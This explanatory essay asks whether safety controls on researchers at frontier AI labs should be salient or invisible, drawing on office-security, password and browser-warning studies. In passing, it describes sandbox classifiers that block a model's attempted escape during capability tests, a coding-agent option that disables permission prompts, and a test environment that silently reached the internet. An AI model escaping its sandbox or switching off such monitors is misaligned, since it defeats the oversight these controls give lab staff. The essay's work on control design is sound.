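# Should safety controls on frontier AI research be salient or invisible to researchers?

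## The question and what counts as a bypass

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, put safety controls on their own researchers. These controls limit who can copy a model, who may test whether it can do serious harm, and what it can access during testing. Researchers notice a *salient control* while working because it interrupts them, requires a response or displays something. An *invisible control* runs in the background, unnoticed during ordinary work. Specialists in usable security, the study of how people deal with security measures, have debated since at least 1999 how visible these measures should be. Hospitals, factories and software companies have faced the same choice with alarms, guards and prompts.

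### A day at a frontier lab

The day below is a composite. Most of its controls are ones that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described publicly. Other labs' controls may differ.

A researcher may want to open the weights of an unreleased model to trace a fault. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, because those are largely filters and monitoring on the developer's own servers. Further training can probably also remove the caution that the model itself has learned. However, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a lab can protect weights by keeping them on secured central servers, whereas its research methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

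The salient control on her request is *two-party control*, which requires a second person to approve access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an arrangement in which she authenticates with a physical security key, types a justification and waits for a colleague to authorize the request. The permission later expires. The invisible control on the same weights is an *egress limit*, a cap on how fast data can leave a protected computing environment. The weights are very large files, so a low enough cap would make a theft slow enough to catch. A researcher can work inside the environment without ever running into the cap.

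Around noon she starts a cyber test of the same model. This is a *dangerous-capability experiment*, a test of whether a model can do serious harm, and labs often reduce the model's safeguards for these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one form, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. The model's usual filters are off because the lab wants to learn what the underlying model can do.

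Containment relies on the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. In the salient version, the researcher must check before every run that the sandbox has no route to the internet and must write into the model's instructions which targets it may attack. In the invisible version, the network blocks outbound traffic by default, and a classifier (here, an automated system that sorts actions into acceptable and forbidden) monitors the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures of both sorts. Its classifier blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so a researcher may first learn of the classifier when it blocks something.

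She spends the afternoon with a coding agent, a model that writes code and runs commands for her in its own sandbox. In the salient form, an approval prompt appears before the agent runs a command or changes a file. In the invisible form, a classifier checks the riskier actions and lets most of them through without involving her. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this invisible design, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the design has since become standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The control becomes visible if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, because the tool then stops the agent and prompts the user.

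### Salience and friction

People who object to salient controls often object to the delay. *Friction* is the time, effort or delay a control adds for the person doing the work, and a control can be salient with little friction. *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction* (Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, 2020) places security measures on a single scale, from those that interrupt nobody and are easy to ignore to those that interrupt people and are impossible to ignore. That scale suits warnings and similar messages, which are the paper's subject. Lab controls need separate dimensions for salience and friction, because a control can delay a researcher by an hour without her ever learning that it exists.

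| | Little friction | Much friction |
|---|---|---|
| Salient | A status light showing that the sandbox is sealed | A typed justification before the weights open |
| Invisible | A background check of an agent's actions that nobody feels | An unexplained slowdown when an egress limit throttles a file transfer |

Researchers can check the status light at a glance, but typing a justification takes some minutes and breaks their train of thought. The designer may want that disruption. Distler and colleagues argue that a moment of unpleasantness can be worthwhile at a security-critical point, provided the experience as a whole stays acceptable.

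With the slowdown, the researcher notices the delay but not the control causing it. She may blame the network and move the job to a faster machine outside the protected environment, defeating a safety measure she didn't know existed. Of the four designs, this one seems the hardest to defend, because it delays researchers without giving them a reason to put up with it.

A control can also move gradually from one cell to another. *Habituation* is the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. A researcher may stop noticing a light that has been green for two hundred days. *Security fatigue* is weariness with security demands that leads people to ignore them or take the easiest option. *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, links it to having to make more security decisions than a person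 can manage. Repetition alone can habituate a rested and willing researcher, whereas fatigue can build up across everything she has to deal with in a day, so that prompts from the coding agent use up patience she would otherwise have had for the weights request.

A *hard stop* is a control that blocks an action and offers no immediate override. Hard stops hinder some researchers much more than others. For example, the default block on outbound traffic is a serious obstacle for a researcher whose test needs the internet but doesn't affect researchers whose tests run offline.

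Friction in the labs will probably grow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest levels of protection for research methods to substantially change how organizations operate, with isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

### Two claims that evidence could contradict

*Complex, but in a good way?* (Distler, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute among security designers. Some designers hid security measures because they got in the way of what users were trying to do, and some went on to automate security decisions altogether. Critics replied that people who never deal with security have no need to understand it, and that poor understanding causes security problems. Each position implies a claim about researchers in a lab.

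The workaround claim is that more interruptions produce more bypasses. Part of this is arithmetic, because each prompt is another chance to evade one. The version worth testing is that more interruptions also lead researchers to evade a larger share of prompts, or to switch the whole control off. A fair test would hold the work and the level of protection constant and vary only the number of interruptions. This version would be wrong if heavily interrupted researchers evaded no larger a share than the others and switched the control off no more often. Comparing a lab's existing controls would not settle it, because a lab has reason to put the most interruptions in front of its most dangerous assets, and any difference in bypasses might come from the assets.

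The awareness claim is that people who do not notice a control take more risks and fail to notice when it stops working. Either part could be true without the other. To test the first part, an experimenter would give two groups the same protection, make it visible to only one, and compare how carefully they work. The group that can see the protection might work less carefully because they rely on it. To test the second part, the experimenter would deliberately disable the control and measure how long it takes anyone to report the fault.

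The two claims are compatible. The workaround claim is about interruption, so it counts against the typed justification but is hardly an objection to the status light. The awareness claim requires only that people notice the control, and a status light might be enough for that. A salient control with little friction could therefore satisfy both sides, unless researchers get used to it and stop noticing it.

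### Three ways a control loses its effect

A *bypass* is any act that leaves a control without effect: switching it off, working around it, or obtaining a standing exemption. In the coding agent, for example, a start-up option with "dangerously" in its name disables every permission prompt. Users can also write rules that always allow a whole class of commands, which amounts to a standing exemption. Anthropic found the broadest of these rules risky enough to suspend them in auto mode. An exemption counts as a bypass even when a manager has signed it, because the control no longer has any effect. Labs do have bypasses in place. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 protections, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to be done.

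A *workaround* is a bypass that someone invents to get legitimate work done, without intent to harm. For example, a researcher might keep a copy of the weights in an ordinary folder to spare the team another round of requests.

An *empty approval* is one given without examining the request, so the procedure is followed but the control does nothing. For example, the second person in two-party control clicks "authorize" between meetings. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users of coding agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. Empty approvals are hard for outsiders to recognize. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been. Some of those reviewers may have looked carefully and judged wrongly,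 which would be an ordinary error, but the record of the dismissal could look the same as if they hadn't looked.

A *silent failure* occurs when a control has stopped working, or never worked, and no one has noticed. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began with a silent failure. A test environment that was supposed to have no internet access was connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew.

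The two designs are prone to different failures. With an approval step, people may approve requests without properly reviewing them. A background filter has no approver who could become careless, and people seldom try to evade something they haven't noticed, but the filter can break without anyone realizing. Comparing the two designs by counting bypasses therefore favors the invisible one from the start.

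Some arithmetic makes the size of the problem plain. Sort a year's risky requests so that each falls under one heading only. Let *b* be the share that people bypassed, *e* the share that they approved without examination, and *s* the share that came in while the control was broken. The share that the control really examined is

1 − *b* − *e* − *s*

and a count of recorded bypasses captures *b* at best.

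Two hypothetical labs each receive 1,000 risky requests in a year. At the first, a person must approve every request. Researchers evade this rule 40 times, and approvers pass another 300 requests without reading them and examine the remaining 660. At the second, a background filter is meant to check every request. Its log records no bypasses, but a faulty update disables the filter for five months. If requests arrive evenly, about 417 go unchecked and the filter examines 583. The second lab has fewer recorded bypasses than the first, 0 compared with 40, but it also examines fewer requests. If the fault lasted only two weeks, the filter would examine about 960 requests, far more than the first lab's approvers, and its log would still show no bypasses.

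Ordinary logs do not separate these cases. A rubber-stamp approval leaves the same justification, name and time as a careful one. A filter that is down records no violations, just like a working filter when there are none to catch. Even the count of known breaches depends on how well someone has searched. After its first scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. A lab can get better evidence by testing the controls deliberately, for example by planting a request that a careful approver would refuse or trying to open an outside connection from within the sandbox.

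### The people a control must handle

A bypass rate also depends on who is subject to the controls. A hurried colleague with legitimate work and a deadline knowingly breaks the rule to save time. A careless colleague approves the wrong request or mislays a security key out of inattention, not to save time. A malicious insider wants to steal the weights or do damage.

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, draws the lines a little differently, separating accidents from negligence. It counts people who know a policy and choose to ignore it as negligent, a category that includes the hurried colleague and some of the careless ones. Distinguishing the hurried from the careless helps when designing controls, because a remedy for one can harm the other. For example, removing a prompt takes away the hurried colleague's reason to evade it, but also a chance for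 the careless colleague to catch a mistake.

Neither salience nor friction does much by itself to stop a malicious insider, who can lie when asked to type a justification. Two-party control is stronger because a thief has to deceive or recruit a second person, but this advantage is lost if the approver does not read requests. An egress limit may catch a thief who does not know about it, and should still slow one who does.

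Anthropic's 2025 standard undertook to guard against "basic" insiders, defined as those without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. It placed "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, meaning anyone who has such access or can request it, whatever their skill. The researcher who asked for the weights in the morning is therefore a sophisticated insider. Her request went through a key, a justification and a colleague, but the standard did not undertake to stop her if she meant harm.

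A workaround by one of these people can help another. A hurried colleague who leaves a copy of the weights in an ordinary folder means no harm, but a malicious insider can then take that copy without giving a justification or getting a second person's approval.

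## Office passwords and access rules

Much of the evidence that interruptions lead to workarounds comes from offices, and the early research was largely about passwords. Security departments in the 1990s tended to blame bad password habits on careless employees. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) argued that the password rules themselves caused many of those habits.

The rising cost of resetting forgotten passwords at a technology company prompted Adams and Sasse's study. SoS-VO's *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the field's history, identifies the company as BT, the British telecoms firm. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from the technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company.

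Half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, according to a footnote. The true share among respondents could therefore be anywhere from half to all of them. One employee said he had to write his password down because he was "forced into changing it every month."

The technology company also required individual passwords for group work, partly so that it could trace each action to one person. Staff thought this made no sense and shared their passwords. Only one interviewee had realized that the company might be tracking who did what, and he used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame. Adams and Sasse describe a downward spiral in which employees who have to get around one rule lose respect for the others and break those more readily. If they are right, adding interruptions would increase both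 the number and the share of controls that people evade. The interviews make this plausible but do not measure it.

The same study also gives some support to the awareness claim. Employees judged threats by what they could see, and one manager dismissed hacking as a problem because he had "no visibility" of it. Security departments had encouraged this by telling staff as little as possible. At the construction company, where protection was weak and the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. The two companies differed in too many other ways for this comparison to test the claim.

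In response, the technology company decided to introduce a single login for people with many passwords, which removed interruptions. It also installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and advised those whose passwords it broke, which interrupted only people with weak passwords.

### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that the decision depended largely on the drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected. The term *compliance budget* refers to the limited effort an employee will put into security before she stops complying.

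In this model, a security demand interrupts an employee's other work. She weighs the burden of complying against the benefits, and she will accept some burden for the organization's sake. The amount she will accept is her budget, and each demand uses up part of it, whichever department imposed it. Once the budget runs out, her compliance declines. The size of the budget varies. *Human factors* (2009), a column about Sasse's work, notes that the same burden weighs differently on different people and at different times.

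A simplified version counts only time. Suppose that control *i* takes *cᵢ* minutes and an employee meets it *nᵢ* times a day. With a budget of *B* minutes a day, she complies as long as

*n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + … ≤ *B*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a login check takes 3 minutes and an employee meets it 15 times a day, so she spends 45 minutes a day on it. Saving her credential in a script, which the policy forbids, takes 5 minutes once. By the second check, the script has saved her more time than it took to set up. Over 20 working days, the checks would take her 15 hours, compared with 5 minutes for the script.

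If she is willing to spend at most 30 minutes a day on the checks, she will tolerate ten of the fifteen. Once she saves the credential, though, it works for all fifteen, so the company also loses the protection of the ten she would have tolerated. She may save it on the first morning, because in the model her decision depends on the effort she expects as well as the effort she has already made.

Now suppose the company shortens the check to 1 minute. The checks then take her 15 minutes a day, and she has no strong reason to evade them. If another department introduces a form that takes 20 minutes a day, the total rises to 35 minutes, which is over budget again. She may then drop whichever control is easier to evade, even if it is the more important one. Neither department would see the cause by looking only at its own control.

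Beautement and colleagues conclude that an organization should spend the budget where compliance matters most, and they think it can also change where employees place the limit. However, 17 interviews cannot establish how many minutes anyone will tolerate. The model also risks being circular, because the usual sign that someone's budget has run out is that she has stopped complying, so an exhausted budget can explain any bypass after the fact. But the model also yields a falsifiable prediction, that people will evade the same check more often after a day full of other security demands. Testing it would require hour-by-hour records of what people did.

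### Shadow security

In a larger interview study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) looked at what employees do once they give up on a rule. They analyzed 118 interviews with staff of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. The company's chief information security officer encouraged people to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviewers asked about the security policies and people's experience of them, but did not encourage anyone to confess to breaking a rule.

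All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway. *Shadow security* is the paper's term for the measures employees devise themselves when they care about security but believe they cannot follow the official policy.

| What got in the way | What employees did instead | Employees who reported it |
|---|---|---|
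| A security mechanism blocked the task | Used unapproved methods, such as having a sender disguise a file's type to get it past a filter | 43 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and took some care to protect the note | 37 |
| Slow set-up of access rights | Logged in with a colleague's account | 13 |
| Problems with the remote network connection | Kept working copies of files on their own laptops | 12 |

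One new team member used other people's logins until he received his own access rights after about four months, when he was about to leave. Another employee had no encrypted memory stick, so he moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterward, which he considered imperfect but reasonable. Deleted files can normally be recovered, so anyone who found the stick might still be able to read them. When employees devise their own workarounds, they guard against the risks they understand and can miss others.

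Management had little chance of noticing any of this, because a borrowed login appears in the records as an ordinary session by the account's owner. Line managers knew more, but they too valued productivity over security, and some arranged access and gave advice based on their own ideas. The three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees felt that the security problems they reported went unnoticed. One had reported that a contractor received a laptop with a director's files still on it. The company did not measure how its controls affected people's work after introducing them. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such an organization can take the absence of complaints as proof that all is well.

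The counts may be too low, because they include only people who mentioned a practice in their interview, and others may have done the same. But they could also be too high, because the researchers interviewed the first people who answered a notice in the company's newsletter, and employees with a grievance may have replied sooner. Someone who borrowed a login once also counts the same as someone who did so every morning, so these interviews can't be used to calculate the share of risky requests that bypassed the control (*b* in the earlier formula).

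The earlier *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) found three reasons for breaking security rules among 126 employees: they did not know about the risk or the rule, complying took too much effort, or complying was impossible. An invisible control could help with all three, since it requires neither knowledge nor effort, but only if it does not block legitimate work. The filter on incoming documents ran in the background, but employees found ways around it once it blocked something. The two papers appear to draw on largely the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

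Kirlappos and colleagues accept that a hard stop may prevent shadow security, but they expect it to cause resentment and increase resistance to other rules. They are more positive about low-effort controls. Nineteen employees said they behaved securely because it took minimal effort or came with some other change at work. In a new wing where nobody had a fixed desk, for example, people could not leave papers out overnight because they might sit elsewhere the next day. Employees noticed that arrangement, so it is better evidence for making controls easy to follow than for making them invisible.

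### Software nobody approved

Sasse co-authored all of these studies, so evidence from another group is valuable. In *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied *shadow IT* at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that employees use for work without the organization's explicit approval or knowledge. The researchers invited about 2,000 people to take a survey, analyzed 450 responses, and interviewed 32 employees.

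Nearly two thirds of respondents said they used self-installed applications on client projects, and 46% said they used them for general work. Such use was common across departments and ranks. The survey counts people, as the earlier interviews did, and does not show how often they used the software or whether it caused harm. Some respondents also seem to have misread the questions. For example, support staff who mainly do internal work answered the part about client projects.

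The firm had a salient control on software from outside its own app store. Employees who installed such software were prompted to justify it, so that they would make the decision consciously. One interviewee said his reason was "always to support a client project." This may have been true every time, but a reviewer can judge almost nothing from an answer that never changes. The typed justification for access to model weights could become just as uninformative if researchers find a sentence that always works.

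Employees could also request software approval through an official online service desk, but they seem to have rarely done so. The same interviewee said the IT department might refuse, leaving him unable to do the job, and described asking as "a negotiation you need to win." If employees expect that asking can only hurt them, they will not ask even if the form is faster. Another interviewee said that when the company's system blocks a website people need, they use a phone that doesn't block it.

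Ignorance explains only part of this. Of the 32 interviewees, 23 linked shadow IT to data leaks, and two realized during the interview that their own habits conflicted with the rules. Van Acken and colleagues call this an awareness-action gap. The gap suggests that making a danger more visible will not by itself change behavior, although the paper still recommends role-specific training.

Six interviewees assumed that the company's defenses would protect them from shadow IT. One imagined a system or a team that would check downloads and tell her to delete anything unsafe. They were partly right, because the firm regularly compared the software in use with a blocklist and emailed employees about violations, but this caught only the programs on the list. These employees relied on an invisible control without knowing its limits, as critics of invisible controls would predict. Whether they would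 have been more careful if they had understood the control better cannot be determined from the interviews.

### Security fatigue

In a study announced in 2016, Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed people about their computer use at home and at work. Most expressed fatigue, although the researchers had not set out to ask about it. Their responses were closer to exhaustion than to the rough calculation people make in the compliance budget model. One participant no longer paid attention to warnings because people grow weary of being "bombarded." Others doubted that anyone would target them, or felt that security was the job of their bank or online store.

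Fatigue and the compliance budget suggest different remedies. An employee who weighs whether a check is worth the effort will comply if it becomes quick enough, but one who is tired of making decisions may avoid even a quick check. NIST's three recommendations accordingly focus more on decisions than on time: ask users to make fewer decisions, make the right choice simple, and keep the choices consistent. A background control does the most to reduce decisions, since it leaves the user none to make. Clear prompts that always work the same way would satisfy the other two recommendations.

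The sample was small and is now old. BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, a reposted news article, reports that the researchers held 40 interviews between January and March 2011, around Washington, D.C., and in central Pennsylvania. The participants were ordinary computer users. NIST planned further interviews with cybersecurity professionals and with employees responsible for sensitive personal data, who would resemble lab researchers more closely. The interviewers did not ask about fatigue, which makes it less likely that they suggested the idea to participants. But the study therefore did not measure how tired each person was, so it cannot show that the more tired participants took more risks.

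None of these interview studies compared salient and invisible versions of the same control among similar employees. They recorded complaints about salient controls. Employees can't complain about a control they have never noticed, so interviews will tend to make invisible designs look better than they are. Participants also had a reason to blame the rules, since the alternative was to blame themselves. Experiments with browser warnings avoid some of these problems by recording what people do. Studies of forced password changes offer similar evidence about an office rule, because researchers could examine the passwords people chose.

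### Forced password changes

For decades, many organizations made employees choose a new password every month or every few months. The rule was meant to lock out any intruder who had secretly obtained a password. It works only if the intruder can't guess the new password from the old one.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested this with records from the University of North Carolina, where staff and students had to change their passwords every three months. The university supplied successive passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, hashed, or scrambled in a way that cannot simply be reversed. The researchers cracked as many as they could, then ran the test on the 7,752 accounts where they had recovered at least one password that was not the account's last.

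For each account, the researchers took one known password and tried to reach a later one through small edits, such as raising a digit by one, doubling a symbol or moving a block of characters. A program learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth, and the researchers rotated the groups until they had tested every account. Schneier on Security's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* gives examples of such edits. A password ending in "tarheels#1" might become "tarheels#2" or "tarheels#11".

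The most successful search found the later password in 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds on average. That was for an *offline* attack, in which the intruder can test unlimited guesses on a private computer, for instance against a stolen encrypted file. In an *online* attack, the intruder has to guess at the login page, which may lock the account after a few errors. A smaller set of edits, used for online attacks, found the later password in 17% of the accounts, averaging fewer than five guesses per success.

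People with strong passwords did this too. Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by estimated password strength and divided them into fifths. Their best search broke 54% of the weakest fifth and only 22% of the next, but between 40% and 44% of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked hard to invent a good password may be unwilling to do it again three months later. That explanation would fit the compliance budget, but they say it needs further tests.

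The university's ordinary records would not have revealed the problem. The system suspended any account whose owner did not change the password, so every active account complied. As with an empty approval, people obeyed the rule in form, but in many accounts the new password did little to keep out an intruder who knew the old one.

The study left out accounts in which the researchers had cracked no usable password, and the owners of those accounts may have been more careful. If all of them had resisted the attack, the success rate across the full set would have been about 31% instead of 41%. The researchers also had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the rule led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. The rule still gave some protection, since the best offline search failed in 59% of the accounts tested, although a better search might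 have broken more of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the annoyance, and suggested dropping the rule, perhaps in exchange for a much stronger password.

NIST's guidance has moved the same way. In answers to common questions about an earlier edition, NIST explained that periodic changes give a false sense of security because attackers can apply the same common transformations that users apply to their old passwords. The current edition, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, became final in 2025 and covers people who log in to government information systems. Its technical chapter, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, forbids mandatory periodic changes but requires a change when there is evidence of compromise. The old practice may persist despite the guidance. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public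 comment on the draft, Hickford (2024) reported that many security professionals still thought NIST recommended expiration.

The current rules move much of the work into the background. Systems may no longer demand a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. They must limit failed login attempts and compare each new password with a list of common and compromised ones, a check that a user notices only if her choice is on the list. They must also accept password managers, programs that store and fill in passwords, so the employee in the invented example could save her credential in a permitted tool built to protect it. Users still have to make some effort, because a password that is the only means of logging in must now have at least 15 characters.

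For approvals on a second device, such as a phone, NIST instead required more effort. Under one older method, a user compared codes on two screens and then tapped to approve the login. Attackers learned to send request after request until the user approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method, because it makes people more likely to approve without comparing the codes. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other, for example by typing it or scanning a barcode. This takes longer than a tap, but it is better evidence that the person approving the login is also the one trying to log in.

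## Browser warnings and phishing lessons

Web browsers show a full-page warning when a site may be dangerous, and some browsers send their makers a record of whether the user turned back or went on. These records cover far more people than the office interviews did.

### How often people click through

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users, mostly in May and June 2013. Many security specialists believed at the time that people ignored warnings, and laboratory studies seemed to support this belief. But participants in those studies often felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

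The browsers showed three main types of warning. Malware warnings concerned sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings concerned sites that trick people into giving away passwords or other information. Both relied on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains. SSL warnings meant the browser could not confirm that it had a private connection to the right site. SSL is an older name for the encryption that protects web connections. The *click-through rate* is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

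| Type of warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings in five of the six categories, so people do not ignore all warnings. The Firefox SSL figure is the least certain because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, shown to people testing unreleased versions.

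Google's list of malware and phishing sites was almost always right, so nearly everyone who dismissed a warning based on it took a real risk. SSL warnings are less reliable because a badly configured site can trigger one without any attack, and the browser usually can't tell the difference. Some of the Chrome users who clicked through SSL warnings may have judged correctly, but the data do not show how many.

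Part of the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings comes from which warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits a second one nine times. The same behavior would give her a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also offered no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. If users would have been especially careful there, leaving those warnings out of the count could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

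In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested how much design mattered by showing a copy of Firefox's warning to a random sample of Chrome users. These users clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. After allowing for a confirmation box that the copy lacked, the researchers attributed between a third and a half of the gap to design. Adding a drawing of a policeman or a criminal to Chrome's warning made little difference. An extra click also made little difference. Of the people who took the first step past the copied warning, 98% also took the second, which suggests that extra steps do little once someone has decided to go on.

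Chrome users paid some attention to what the warnings were about. They dismissed 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity, but 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer. The second kind was the most common, and users dismissed it fastest, clicking through about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. Users may instead have kept meeting the error on sites where they had learned to expect it.

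Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, dismissed 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Among Chrome users, however, those on Linux dismissed fewer malware warnings than those on Windows. Still, an AI lab should not assume that its researchers will heed warnings better than the public does.

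The older experiments that Akhawe and Felt review also cast doubt on the status light, the low-friction control that seemed able to satisfy both sides of the debate. In one, eye tracking showed that none of 16 people looked at the browser's lock icon while browsing normally. In another, simulated phishing attacks fooled 90% of the people who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. These were small laboratory studies of designs that are now obsolete, but they suggest that people can fail to notice a visible display.

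### A warning that worked without being understood

Google later rebuilt Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, who describe the work in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, at least not to continue to the site.

The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about servers, credentials and operating systems. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The old warning gave leaving and continuing equal prominence, whereas the new one had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced."

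For a month in 2014, the researchers showed users of pre-release Chrome different versions of the warning at random and measured *adherence*, the share of warnings at which people turned back.

| Version of the warning | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference. The experiment did not include the old text in the new layout, so it can't rule out that the two changes worked better together. When Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The effect therefore did not depend on novelty, at least for a warning that most users saw no more than once a month.

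The new text barely improved people's understanding of the warning. The researchers collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed people the text of different warnings. They asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, which is correct, or the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% of people chose the correct answer, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text, but guessing would have produced about 50%. The researchers also asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's site. With either text, only 18% chose bank statements, and most people thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

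People can thus behave more cautiously without understanding the danger any better. That caution is useful for warnings where turning back is nearly always right, but less useful for two-party control, where the second person has to distinguish good requests from bad ones. A bright "refuse" button might increase refusals without improving decisions.

Higher adherence also does not necessarily mean greater safety. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so some of the additional people who turned back may have given up on a harmless site. Others may have opened the site in a different browser, which Chrome could not record. The researchers found no complaints on Chrome's help pages from people who couldn't find the link, but they had no direct way to count those who switched. Mozilla had the same worry when it redesigned Firefox's warning. Its *Designing Better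 Security Warnings* (2019) lists keeping users from switching to another browser among the project's business goals.

### How quickly people stop noticing

Most people saw an SSL warning about once a month, but a researcher may see several prompts a day, which makes habituation a bigger concern. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held attention better in their experiments.

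A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight or whether people get bored of the changes themselves, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms: with a symbol, on a red background, shaking, or zooming in. Attention declined during each session and across the week, with some recovery between days. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly, but it did not recover better overnight.

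The same researchers then tested what people do. For three weeks, students downloaded and reviewed three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's requested permissions. Students were instructed to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as recording through the microphone at any time, and warned that they might lose their course credit if they ignored this too often. Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part for long enough to count. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

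At the start, both groups of students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings rotated among 16 designs rejected 76%. The declines were 32 and 11 percentage points, so varying the design prevented about two thirds of the drop. The experiment didn't test whether the advantage would last for three months or a year, which is the relevant period for a lab.

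Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who installed a dangerous app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group that saw changing designs did much better. That is a good reason to think habituation caused the difference between the groups, but the lack of consequences could still explain the 11-point decline.

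The experiment is relevant to the workaround claim because the students evaded a growing share of prompts as the warnings accumulated. But they all saw warnings at a similar rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated warnings from the effect of time. An earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, varied the frequency directly. Showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. An approver used to frequent requests would likely miss the one that differed from the rest, which is how empty approvals become dangerous.

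### Why most alarms can be false

More than a third of the permission warnings the students saw listed a dangerous permission. Real warnings can be right far less often, even when the detector that triggers them seems accurate.

Suppose people take 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- Correct warnings: 90% of 10 = 9
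- False alarms: 5% of 9,990 ≈ 500
- Total warnings: about 509

Only 9 of the 509 warnings are right, or under 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of warnings that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When dangerous actions are rare, false alarms outnumber correct warnings. Even if a detector caught all 10 dangerous actions, only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. For half the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

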